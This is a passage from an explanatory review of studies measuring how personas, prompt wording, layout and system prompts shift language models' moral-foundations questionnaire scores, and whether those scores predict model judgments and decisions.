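| Llama 4 Scout | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Grok 4 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.87 |

DeepSeek V3 has the smallest persona effect relative to noise, but its S is still nearly twice its repeat deviation on both foundations. Averaging ten replies reduces the noise to about 0.14 on purity, and removing this remaining noise would lower the model's purity S only from 0.87 to about 0.86.

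Persona effects would be harder to separate from noise if a researcher asked DeepSeek V3 each question only once. On purity, the difference between two single replies has a noise of about 0.6 points, over half the typical difference between two personas. With Claude, one reply per question would be nearly as good as ten.

Purity has a higher S than authority in 14 of the 15 models. Personas shift loyalty about as much as authority, and care and fairness less. In GPT-4o Mini, S is 0.71 for loyalty, and the overall S of 0.66 implies an average of 0.52 for care and fairness. The same calculation gives about 0.72 for care and fairness in both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, where S is 0.98 or more on each of the other three foundations. Care and fairness may move less partly because most models rate them above 4 by default, so the scale leaves personas little room to raise them.

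R also makes small differences look large. Sonnet's R is 147 for purity and 80 for authority, but this gap could come from about 13 stray answers out of 6,000 for purity and about 24 for authority. The standard error on the purity figure is 48. Costa and colleagues compare R and S by their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across models divided by the mean, and get 152% for R and 13% for S. Much of the 152% comes from using a reciprocal. For purity, the coefficient of variation across the 15 models is about 186% for R but about 79% for the repeat deviation. Models still differ far more in repeatability than in susceptibility, which has a coefficient of variation of about 16% for purity.

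Across models, repeatability is almost uncorrelated with how much personas change the scores (r ≈ −0.03, p = 0.91). Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is the most repeatable model in the test, but personas change its scores about as much as they change the average model's. The name "moral robustness" is therefore somewhat misleading for R, which measures only repeatability and would be infinite for a program that answered 3 to every question.

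### A Christmas traditionalist, a football fan and a statistician

S summarizes 100 personas in one number, so Costa and colleagues also show the average profiles of three personas that shift the scores in different ways.

- Persona 25 is "a traditionalist who firmly believes Christmas should be celebrated only in December". It raises authority and purity.
- Persona 75 belongs to ultrAslan, the hardcore fan group of the Turkish football club Galatasaray. It raises loyalty and fairness.
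- Persona 86 is a skeptical statistician who worries about misinterpreting the results of dimensionality reduction, a technique for simplifying data. It lowers all five scores.

Averaged over the models, the individualizing-binding gap is 1.92 with no persona, −0.41 for the traditionalist, 0.74 for the football fan and 1.78 for the statistician. Only the traditionalist scores higher on the binding foundations than on care and fairness, and its gap is lower than any model's default.

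The traditionalist's description includes nothing about obedience, chastity or politics. The models seem to have inferred a whole moral outlook from the word "traditionalist" and one opinion about the calendar. Similarly, a few biographical details in the conservative life stories produced very high authority and purity scores. The inference may be reasonable, but without answers from real people, we can't tell whether it is accurate or a caricature.

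The gap can stay almost the same even when every score drops. The statistician's scores all fall by similar amounts, so the gap narrows by only 0.14. Costa and colleagues describe the drop as especially large on loyalty, authority and purity. That can be true only relative to the starting scores, because a narrower gap means that care and fairness lost slightly more points on average than those three did.

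A statistician who is wary of strong claims might avoid the top of any rating scale, so the low scores could reflect cautious answering rather than a lack of moral concern. This persona causes a large shift as measured by S but almost none as measured by the gap. Researchers could separate the two kinds of change by subtracting each persona's average rating before computing S, much as Haslett and colleagues rescaled ratings in their study of nationality. The ratings for every persona, model and question are public, so this would need no new requests.

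Another version of the paper includes profiles of more personas, averaged over a slightly different set of models that includes the GPT-5 family. The gaps in the last column are calculated from the scores.

| Persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health clinic director | 4.41 | 4.69 | 2.49 | 2.40 | 1.61 | 2.38 |
| Official who enforces fair-trade rules | 4.06 | 4.68 | 2.61 | 2.80 | 1.86 | 1.95 |
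| Fan of the game Arknights | 4.49 | 4.61 | 3.75 | 2.87 | 2.44 | 1.53 |
| Elderly resident of Mexico City | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.35 | 0.93 |
| Small-town mayor who welcomes a supermarket | 3.73 | 3.65 | 3.58 | 3.43 | 2.31 | 0.58 |
| Proud resident of Torregaveta, Italy | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.44 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 0.39 |
| Property developer in Ho Chi Minh City | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 3.23 | 1.88 | 0.34 |
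| Average over the personas | 4.17 | 4.25 | 3.16 | 2.83 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| No persona | 4.09 | 4.36 | 2.45 | 2.49 | 1.94 | 1.93 |

The Torregaveta resident and the property developer have nearly the same gap for opposite reasons. The resident scores high on everything, while the developer has the lowest care and fairness scores in the table. Some of the shifts seem to follow single words in the descriptions. For example, the fair-trade official scores 4.68 on fairness but slightly below average on care.

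Almost all of the personas make the models answer less like a strong liberal. The average gap is 1.41 with a persona, compared with 1.93 without one. Almost all of the change comes from higher scores on the binding foundations, with the largest increase, 0.71 points, on loyalty. The paper says that purity has the largest relative difference, but by its own figures purity rises by 24% and loyalty by 29%. Loyalty may rise most because many of the descriptions express attachment to a team, a town, a family business or a favourite artist.

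### Reading the probabilities of the digits

Ten replies per question give only a rough estimate of how variable a model is. For the five OpenAI models whose next-token probabilities are available (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano), Costa and colleagues could compute the variance directly from the probability $p_n$ of each digit and the expected rating $\mu$:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{n=0}^{5}(n-\mu)^2\,p_n$$

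Each question then needs one request instead of ten, and replies that start with words instead of a number are almost no longer a problem. The interface returns log probabilities, which differ from the model's raw scores only by a constant that cancels when the six digits' probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

If the list of tokens the interface returns is missing a digit, the researchers give that digit the lowest probability on the list, which makes the model look very slightly more variable than it is.

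With the probabilities, a researcher can calculate S and R at any temperature without asking the model again. R falls rapidly as the temperature rises, and goes to infinity as the temperature approaches 0. S changes much less because it depends only on average ratings. For example, if a model answers 4 three times as often as 3 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces its standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.004, which raises R from 2.3 to over 200. Its average rating moves only from 3.75 to 4.

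An R value is therefore hard to interpret without its temperature. Costa and colleagues justify using 0.1 by arguing that the five models' R curves are further apart at low temperatures and never cross, so the models would rank the same anywhere in the tested range.

These curves don't cover the models with the lowest R. At a temperature of 0.1, even slight preferences become strong. A model that prefers one rating to another by 52% to 48% at a temperature of 1 will prefer it by about 69% to 31% at 0.1, and any clearer preference becomes nearly absolute. An average deviation of 0.31 for DeepSeek V3 would require neighbouring ratings to be close to tied in more than half of all combinations of persona and question, or ratings further apart to be tied in fewer of them.

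That is possible, but it would require many ties. Other sources of randomness could contribute. Companies may apply the temperature setting differently, and reasoning adds randomness in models that reason before they answer, such as Grok 4. DeepSeek V3 answers without that step and is just as variable, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could check for ties in DeepSeek and Llama by running the published models on their own computers and reading the digit probabilities.

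### Personas that produced no answer

In the May 2026 version, when a model never rated one or more questions as a given persona, the researchers dropped that persona for that model only. In the other version, they allowed up to 40 more attempts after the first ten failed, and if any question still had no rating, they removed the persona for every model. That rule removed nine personas and left 91. The nine include the Galatasaray fan and the skeptical statistician, two of the three personas that the paper uses to illustrate large shifts.

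Dropping personas with unusual profiles lowers S, because they are furthest from the average. Dropping them for one model and not another also makes the models' S values less comparable, since they come from slightly different lists of personas. The effect is probably small when a model loses only a few personas out of 100, but differences of a few hundredths between models are not worth interpreting.

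The moose researcher and a curriculum developer who designs language courses had the most failures, with 96 and 92 across Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Neither description is controversial, and Costa and colleagues couldn't explain the pattern.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with by far the most failed rows, also has the highest S. Most failures in the test were replies that opened in character before giving a rating. Opening in character may lead a model to give a rating that fits the persona more closely, which could be raising Gemini's S. The paper doesn't test this, but one could compare S between replies that start with the rating and replies that start in character.

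Costa and Vicente later used a simpler method. They asked for a single token, accepted it if it was a digit from 0 to 5, and otherwise asked again. After ten failures, they let the model write more and looked for the rating in the text. Across 12 versions of the models, they kept 360,009 ratings and excluded 26.

### Whether post-training sets one and pre-training the other

Costa and colleagues argue that post-training determines R and that pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, determines S. They base this on how R and S vary between and within model families.

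Model family accounts for 96% of the variation between models in the logarithm of R. A permutation test, which shuffles the family labels at random many times to see how often chance would do as well, gave p < 0.00002. Models also group by family in the table of repeat deviations, with the two Claude models at the top, Gemini and GPT in the middle, and Llama, Grok and DeepSeek at the bottom. Larger models in a family are not systematically more or less repeatable.

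For S, family explains 54% of the variance (p = 0.137), which the researchers take as a sign that S has no family structure. But this test could easily miss a moderately strong family effect. With 15 models in six families, five of which have only two members, randomly assigned family labels would explain about 36% of the variance on average. Family would have to explain roughly 66% to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary analysis of variance. After correcting for the number of groups, the best estimate is about 28% for S, compared with 94% for log R. These results suggest that family matters much more for R than for S, but 15 models are too few to tell whether it matters for S at all.

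One observation does support the researchers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast have the highest S, but the other models in their families, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Grok 4, are well inside the range of the remaining models. If each company's training gave its models a characteristic S, those two should be high too.

The evidence about size is just as weak. Most companies don't publish how large their models are, so the researchers ranked the models by size within each series, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, Mini and the full model. S rises by 0.056 for each step up (standard error 0.035, p = 0.150). They call this a mild dependence on size, although the p-value is about the same as the one they take to show that family has no effect. In the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version, Costa and colleagues instead reported a mild family effect and a clear size effect, with larger models more susceptible.

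On authority and purity, S rises with model size in the GPT-4.1 series and is higher for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o Mini. But S is lower for Grok 4 than for Grok 4 Fast on both foundations, and the Llama model with the higher S on one foundation has the lower S on the other. The models in one of the seven series, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, differ by version, not size.

Even a clear answer about the effect of model family would not separate pre-training from post-training. Models from one company usually share data and methods at both stages, so a large family effect on R could come from either stage, or from the way the company runs its models. A small family effect on S is also ambiguous. It might arise because companies pre-train on much the same text, as Costa and colleagues suggest, or because they use similar post-training to teach models to follow instructions. It might also come from the test,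 since any model that adopts a persona at all will shift its answers by a similar amount when given the same 100 descriptions, 30 questions and six-point scale.

DeepSeek built V3.1 on V3's pre-trained model, with some additional training on long documents, and then post-trained it again. If pre-training fixes S, the two models should have similar values. From V3 to V3.1, however, S rose from 0.87 to 1.16 on purity and from 0.77 to 0.93 on authority, with standard errors of about 0.05. The repeat deviations fell from 0.45 to 0.36 on purity and from 0.41 to 0.32 on authority. This is a single pair, and the additional pre-training may have contributed, but the comparison counts against the idea that pre-training alone fixes S.

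Costa and Vicente report stronger evidence against it. Additional training after the normal process sharply raised S in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3. This shows that later training can change S, though pre-training may still be the main influence on it in ordinary models.

A more direct test would be to give the 100 personas to an open-weight model before and after post-training. DeepSeek and Meta have published pre-trained versions of V3 and Llama 4. These aren't trained to follow instructions, so the prompt would have to be a text for the model to continue, such as a questionnaire that the tour guide has partly filled in. If post-training sets R, the two versions should differ widely in their repeat deviations, and if pre-training sets S, their persona effects should be about the same size.

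All 15 models in the ranking date from 2024 and 2025. Costa and Vicente have since run the same 100-persona test on Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. They compare each model with retrained copies of itself, so those runs do not update the comparison between companies.

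## Irrelevant text, wording and the system prompt

A persona effect has to be larger than the changes that occur without a persona prompt. One of these is repeat noise, the variation in a model's answers when researchers send an identical prompt again. In the 100-persona test, it was smaller than the persona effect in all 15 models. But two studies, or a study and a real conversation, can also differ in the text before the question, the layout of the answers and the system prompt.

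### Fifty book dialogues

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether unrelated text changes the scores of two now outdated models, davinci-002 and PaLM. They drew 50 random dialogues from BookCorpus, a large collection of books, and gave the models the MFQ-30 after each one. They reasoned that a moral leaning that changes with the surrounding text is unlikely to distort a model's behaviour in other tasks, while one that stays consistent across all 50 dialogues might.

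Davinci-002's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores varied less overall. The results appear only as plots, so it is hard to compare the scores' spread with the effect of a political persona on the same model.

Random text and personas may affect the foundations differently. Loyalty was among the steadiest scores after the book dialogues, but in the newer models that Costa and colleagues tested, personas shifted loyalty about as much as authority, and care much less. If personas only made answers less stable, the two patterns should look more alike. This is weak evidence, though, because the models are years apart.

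As with moral robustness (R), a steady score doesn't prove that a model has a steady value.

### Characters after a chat about chess

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a simulated character keeps its values when the conversation has been about something else. The study used the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) instead of the MFQ. Psychologists use the PVQ-40 to score ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and power.

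Researchers told a model to play a character, such as Gandalf from J. R. R. Tolkien's novels. A second copy of the model played a human user, and the two exchanged three messages on one of five topics: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. The researchers then inserted a survey question as the user's next message, asking each question separately after the same conversation. They did this with 21 models, 60 Tolkien characters and 50 real-world personas.

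The study measured two kinds of stability. Ipsative stability is how well one character keeps the order of its own values from one conversation to another. Rank-order stability is how well a group of characters keeps its order on a single value.

| Character | Benevolence (chess) | Tradition (chess) | Power (chess) | Benevolence (poem) | Tradition (poem) | Power (poem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
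| Bilbo | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Aragorn | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Saruman | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

All three characters put benevolence first, tradition second and power third after both conversations, so ipsative stability is perfect. But the order of the characters on benevolence changes. Bilbo is first after chess and last after the poem, while Aragorn and Saruman each move up a place. A rank correlation puts a number on this:

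$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of places a character moves and $n$ is the number of characters. Here it is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5. So a model can have a very stable set of priorities while the differences between its characters come and go.

With no persona, the best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an ipsative stability of 0.84. Its rank-order stability was only 0.43 when it played Tolkien characters and 0.50 when it played real-world personas. The two GPT-3.5 versions had rank-order stabilities of 0.20 and 0.15 when playing the Tolkien characters.

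Every model was below the human figures of 0.57 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 for adults followed from age 20 to 28. The comparison favours the models, because the people had years to change and the models had only a short chat.

The topic causes only part of this instability. Random variation between runs and the order of the answer options also changed the ranks, because each character answered each question once per conversation, at the model's default settings and with the options in random order.

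Longer conversations made the characters less distinct. In Mixtral, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, while ipsative stability hardly changed. Kovač and colleagues found from the profiles that the characters were drifting towards similar values.

If the same is true of the MFQ, moral susceptibility (S) overstates how much two personas would differ late in a conversation, because Costa and colleagues put the persona description right before each question. But the models in the two studies are at least a generation apart, and newer ones may stay in character longer.

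### Layout, labels and negation

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires, including some from a moral foundations scale, to 15 open models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had to answer yes or no at a temperature of 0. The researchers then changed details that a human respondent would barely notice.

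Falcon-7B, a small model, gave a valid answer to every question in the original layout and to none when the researchers added a space after a colon. GPT-4 was much steadier, but changes such as replacing "Answer:" with "Response:" still altered 5% to 12% of its answers.

The harder test was negation. A model that agrees an action can be done even if it could harm an innocent person should disagree that such an action should not be done. Of the 15 models that reliably gave valid answers, ten were consistent at about the chance rate or below it. A model that agrees with every statement passes a test that changes only the order of the options, but always fails this one. The MFQ-30's foundation scores can't reveal that a model does this, because agreeing with any of the questionnaire's statements raises a score.

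Shu and colleagues tested whether models answered consistently when the order of the options changed, when the options switched between yes/no and true/false, and under two kinds of negation. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached the required consistency of at least 0.6 on all four tests. The researchers chose this threshold by inspecting the results.

Across ten models, adding any personality description made answers to questions and their negated versions less consistent on average, and so did adding the sentence "You are a normal person." Consistency rose on some questionnaires that matched the persona, such as extroversion items for an extrovert. Comparisons of persona effects with noise may therefore underestimate the noise if they measure it without a persona.

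Option labels can matter even more when a model has to choose between two outcomes. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. They changed the prompt while keeping the dilemma the same and counted how often the model's choice changed.

| Model | Labels "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | The two outcomes in swapped order | Double bars between sections |
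|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 11% |

The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B, this would probably affect no more than 11% of answers, the share that changed when the researchers added only separators.

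They also found that a model's tendency to pick one label can look like a moral preference. In the study they replicated, the outcome that spared pets was labeled "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2", so a model that usually answers "Case 1" would seem to prefer pets to people. After they balanced the options, two versions of the OLMo model still chose "Case 2" in 96% and 99% of the dilemmas.

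These figures probably overstate the problem for the MFQ, because a small nudge can flip a choice between two terrible outcomes, while a rating of 5 for cruelty must drop several points to become a low one. But Andersen and Dichas found a similar problem on the MFQ-30 when they reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement instead of strong disagreement, and converted the answers back before scoring.

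They measured how far each model was from the average Norwegian using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the model's five scores, $\mu$ is the Norwegians' average scores, and $\Sigma$ describes how much Norwegians vary on each foundation and how the foundations vary together. A difference counts for less if Norwegians often differ in the same way. For individual Norwegians, $d^2$ averages about 5, because there are five scores.

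Reversing the scale lowered the figure for Google's Gemma 4 from 5.42 to 2.80 and for Qwen3-14B from 8.98 to 4.42. A preference for certain digits would have this kind of effect, since a high digit raises a score on one scale and lowers it on the other. The smaller Qwen3-8B passed the attention check 99% of the time on the normal scale and only 30% on the reversed one, which suggests that it responded more to the digits than to their meaning.

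Andersen and Dichas couldn't tell which scale order was closer to a model's real profile, so for the two models that passed with both orders they used the midpoint of the two sets of scores. Using these midpoints, a persona describing an ordinary Nordic survey respondent lowered Gemma's figure from 3.65 to 2.05, or 44%. Reversing the scale with no persona had produced a drop of 48%. A study that used one scale order for the default profile and the other for the persona could therefore report a large persona effect that came entirely from the format.

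Other details of the prompt determined whether a model produced a measurable profile. NorMistral-7B, a Norwegian model, answered almost every item with a 1 until the researchers ended the prompt with "Svar:", the Norwegian for "Answer:". They tried four versions of this ending, and all four gave the same order of foundations. When they put the whole questionnaire into one prompt, none of the three Qwen models produced a usable answer.

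### Changing only the system prompt

How well questionnaire scores apply to chat products depends on how much the companies' system prompts change the scores. A literature search in October 2026 found no study that compares the same model's MFQ scores with an empty system prompt, a line such as "You are a helpful assistant" and a real product's system prompt, though one may exist.

The closest MFQ test is the Norwegian one, in which Andersen and Dichas added a persona to the system prompt and kept the user's message the same. Besides the Nordic respondent, they used one persona that described the individualizing foundations and another that described the binding ones. They added up how far the scores for each group of foundations moved between these two personas. The totals were 32.6 for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B, or about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.7 points per item on the six-point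 scale.

The system prompt can therefore change a model's scores a lot when it describes the values to express. In two of the models that failed the attention check, the same personas changed the answers by 0.15 points or less. We can't infer much from either result about a system prompt that doesn't mention values.

*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave models half of each of 100 people's survey answers and had them predict the rest. The system prompt told the models to be consistent respondents, and rewording that instruction made little difference. When the prompt asked for inconsistent responses instead, the models agreed with the real people less often than chance. This suggests that the meaning of a system prompt matters more than its phrasing, at least for predicting answers from other answers.

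Kirgis used APIs, while Oliver and colleagues used public chat pages. The two studies also used different models and instructions, so a difference between their results can't be attributed to the companies' system prompts.

The missing experiment would take 900 requests per model (30 items, ten repeats and three system prompts), compared with the 30,000 that Costa and colleagues needed for their personas.

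### Where the persona goes

Researchers also put the persona in different places. In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026), as in Andersen and Dichas's work, the system prompt assigns the persona and the main prompt contains the questionnaire task. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the World Values Survey, in which a system message comes before the user's question and the persona text can't change the order of the answer options.

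*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) instead puts the persona in the user message, which describes the person in Lithuanian and then gives the scale and the questions. The system message only sets the format of the reply. Costa and colleagues' procedure also puts the persona in the user message.

Placement could matter because post-training teaches models to treat system prompts and user messages differently. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the same block of essay-writing rules in the system prompt and in the user's message, and counted how many rules the models followed. With 160 rules, moving the block to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

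Following 160 writing rules is a different task from playing one character, so these numbers don't give the size of the effect on a moral profile. But they weaken the assumption that a persona always has a stronger effect in the system prompt. A ranking of models by how far personas move their scores might change if the persona were put in the other message. Costa and colleagues could check this by rerunning their 100 personas, this time in the system prompt.

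### Two hundred random people

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, concluded that personas change a model's moral views very little. They gave the MFQ-30 and a newer, 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered every question as 200 personas with randomly drawn age, sex, income, religion, occupation, ethnic group and country. They then repeated the experiment with two more sets of 200.

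For every model, the answers from the three sets correlated at about 0.99. On average, about 60% of the answers to a question were the same option, and for some questions over 95% were. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet strongly agreed in more than 90% of their answers that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. Lee and colleagues call this persistence "inertia".

The correlation of 0.99 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares averages over 200 personas with averages over another 200. The expected correlation between two such sets is roughly

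$$r \approx \frac{V}{V + s^2/n}$$

where $V$ is how much the average ratings vary from question to question, $s$ is the standard deviation between personas on the same question, and $n$ is the number of personas in a set. Suppose the question averages have a standard deviation of 0.8, so $V$ is 0.64, and the personas differ by a full point. With 200 personas, $r$ is 0.64/0.645, or 0.992. Personas could therefore differ as much as they do in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most susceptible model in the 100-persona test, and the three sets would still agree almost perfectly. Two random samples of 200 people from the same country would agree closely for the same reason.

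Lee and colleagues also found that the variance of the scores falls as they add more personas, and took this as a sign of deep tendencies in the models. But the average of any set of varied answers becomes more stable as the set grows.

The share of answers on one option is better evidence because it reflects individual personas, and it is consistent with the results of Costa and colleagues. If 60% of personas choose a 4 and 20% each choose a 3 and a 5, the standard deviation is 0.63, and it is higher if some choose a 1 or a 2. The lowest S among the 15 models was 0.66. The two studies could therefore have found much the same distribution, although one emphasizes the 60% who give the same answer and the other the spread.

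The averages did move, if a comparison between studies is fair. GPT-4o's individualizing-binding gap, calculated from Lee and colleagues' scores, is 0.98, 1.00 and 1.06 in the three persona sets, compared with the 2.20 that Costa and colleagues measured with no persona. Lee and colleagues subtract each model's overall average from its scores, but this doesn't change the gap. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and Lee and colleagues asked for answers as letters instead of digits. Their score tables cover only the persona sets, so the same comparison isn't possible within their study.

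In all seven models, the personas still rated care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity on average. The average moderate American does too, so this order alone doesn't show that a model is resisting its personas. A single persona can also reverse the order, as the Christmas traditionalist did with a gap of −0.41, without much effect on an average over 200 personas.

Lee and colleagues may also have weakened the effect by drawing each persona trait separately. One of their examples is a 33-year-old Black Muslim man who was born in Macao, lives in Italy, runs a farm, has the highest possible income and never went beyond early childhood education. A model can probably infer less about this man's morals than about the Christmas traditionalist's.

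## Whether a shifted profile changes what the model does

Someone who gives a chatbot the persona of a Christmas traditionalist probably cares more about the advice it gives or the people it favours than about its MFQ-30 scores. Researchers have compared questionnaire answers with judgments and decisions in several ways, but have rarely given the same personas both the questionnaire and a decision to make.

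### A donation to Save the Children

Abdulhai and colleagues tested this in 2023 with davinci-002, the outdated GPT-3 model from their political tests. They first looked for one-line prompts that would raise the model's score on one foundation relative to the others. They listed 25 candidates, such as "You are a kind person" for care and "You love your country" for loyalty, and kept the most effective prompt for each foundation. They found no prompt that raised fairness without also raising care. The prompt that raised purity most was originally a candidate for authority.

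The model then played a person talking to a charity employee who was raising money for Save the Children. The researchers supplied the employee's lines, partly from an existing collection of such conversations. If the model seemed willing to give, the employee offered a choice of $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250, and the researchers used the model's probability for each amount to calculate an average hypothetical gift.

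| Prompt | Purpose | Mean gift | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | Raise loyalty | $144.87 | 6.35 |
| "You believe that some people are more important than others." | Raise purity | $112.45 | 14.91 |
| "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | Raise fairness | $108.07 | 17.15 |
| "You believe in traditional roles." | Raise authority | $97.71 | 35.91 |
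| "You are politically liberal." | Political label | $95.86 | 7.61 |
| None | Comparison | $92.66 | 15.17 |
| "You do not like to cause harm." | Raise care | $88.09 | 34.64 |
| "You are politically moderate." | Political label | $79.36 | 10.43 |
| "You are politically conservative." | Political label | $23.93 | 50.81 |

The paper doesn't define the spread, but it must be a standard deviation. If $50.81 were the standard error of 20 runs, the standard deviation would be about $227, which is impossible for gifts between $0 and $250.

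Abdulhai and colleagues emphasize that the model gave 39% less with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt. Most of that difference comes from the loyalty prompt, since the care prompt produced about the same gift as no prompt. Those two gifts differ by less than $5, and with 20 runs the standard error of the difference is about $8. The results for the authority and liberal prompts can't be distinguished from those for no prompt either. The loyalty prompt's effect is too large to attribute to chance, but it may not have changed the model's usual answer. Its $145 average could come from a 30% probability of giving $250 and a 70% probability of giving $100.

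The number of runs is unclear, because the method section lists 20 per prompt but the results section describes the conservative persona as refusing to donate in seven runs out of ten. If it refused 70% of the time, its average gift when it did give was about $80, almost the same as the moderate persona's. The low conservative average therefore seems to come almost entirely from refusals. In the sample dialogue, the employee asks whether the model is interested in protecting children's rights, and the model replies that it isn't interested in donating, though no one has mentioned money yet.

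The researchers conclude that differences in foundation scores correspond to differences in behaviour. But the experiment doesn't show that the scores, or any moral weighting behind them, caused the gifts, because the same prompt produced both. The prompt "You would sacrifice yourself for your country" could raise the loyalty score because it mentions a country and raise the gift because it mentions sacrifice. The fairness prompt mentions the poor, which gives the model a reason to donate to charity whatever its fairness score.

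Foundation scores don't easily explain the conservative result either. Conservatives tend to value loyalty and authority, yet the loyalty prompt raised donations and the conservative prompt lowered them. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which American conservatives gave more than liberals. They suggest that GPT-3 differed because its conservative profile did not resemble that of real conservatives. It's also possible that the model associated the word "conservative" with turning down charities.

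Because the researchers used one prompt per foundation, they could not separate the effect of the foundation from the effect of the wording. They could have run the donation task on all 25 candidate prompts and checked whether those that raised loyalty more also raised donations more.

### Abstract values and concrete cases

In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues tested, without personas, whether models' questionnaire answers match their judgments of particular acts. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the MFQ-30 and 68 of the wrongdoing vignettes from Clifford's set in the same conversation. They ran 100 conversations per model in each order and treated each conversation as one survey respondent. After they removed invalid replies, 189 conversations remained for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. They dropped Llama 2 and Gemini Pro because those models gave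 too few usable answers.

They first measured consistency within each test using Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items on a foundation, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the summed score. Alpha is high when respondents who rate one item highly also tend to rate the others highly.

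| Respondents | Alpha on the MFQ-30 | Alpha on the vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 was about as consistent as people on both tests, and Claude was consistent only on the vignettes.

The researchers then tried to predict each respondent's vignette ratings from the five MFQ scores. Among people, the scores explained 17% to 38% of the variance in the ratings, and the matching foundation was always a significant predictor. For example, people who scored higher on purity judged purity violations more harshly. The scores explained only 1% to 6% of the variance in GPT-4's conversations and 4% to 10% in Claude's. Five columns of random numbers would explain about 3%, so GPT-4's scores predicted its ratings little better than chance, although its loyalty score did predict its loyalty ratings. In Claude's conversations,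 the purity score predicted the ratings for every foundation and had a larger effect on judgments of disloyalty than on judgments of impurity. That looks more like a general harshness that varied between conversations than a concern with purity.

Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, which they define as endorsing a value in the abstract while judging concrete cases in a way that conflicts with it. The data don't fully support that label, because human respondents differ in their values, while 100 conversations with one model differ mainly by chance. A model might consistently rate care as very important and condemn cruelty, apart from occasional random slips. Its slips on the questionnaire would be unrelated to its slips on the vignettes, so its scores on one would not predict its scores on the other, even though its values and judgments agree. The no-persona tests by Costa and colleagues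 and by Kirgis both showed a lean towards care and fairness, so models' average scores on the two instruments do broadly agree.

GPT-4 wasn't noticeably harsher on cruelty after giving high care ratings earlier in the same conversation, so the temporary shift in its scores didn't carry over to its judgments. A persona shift is much larger, so it would be a fairer test.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models with each other instead. They gave each model the MFQ, then asked it for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. GPT-4o scored the advice by whether it favoured the relevant foundation. For every foundation, the correlation between a model's questionnaire score and its advice score was weakly positive or negative.

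The models' scores on different questionnaires were related, however. Models with higher authority scores also scored higher on a test of benevolent sexism (r = 0.43), as people do, but their advice didn't follow this pattern. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt survey questions may trigger trained caution that ordinary requests don't. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but used many words about warmth in reference letters for women.

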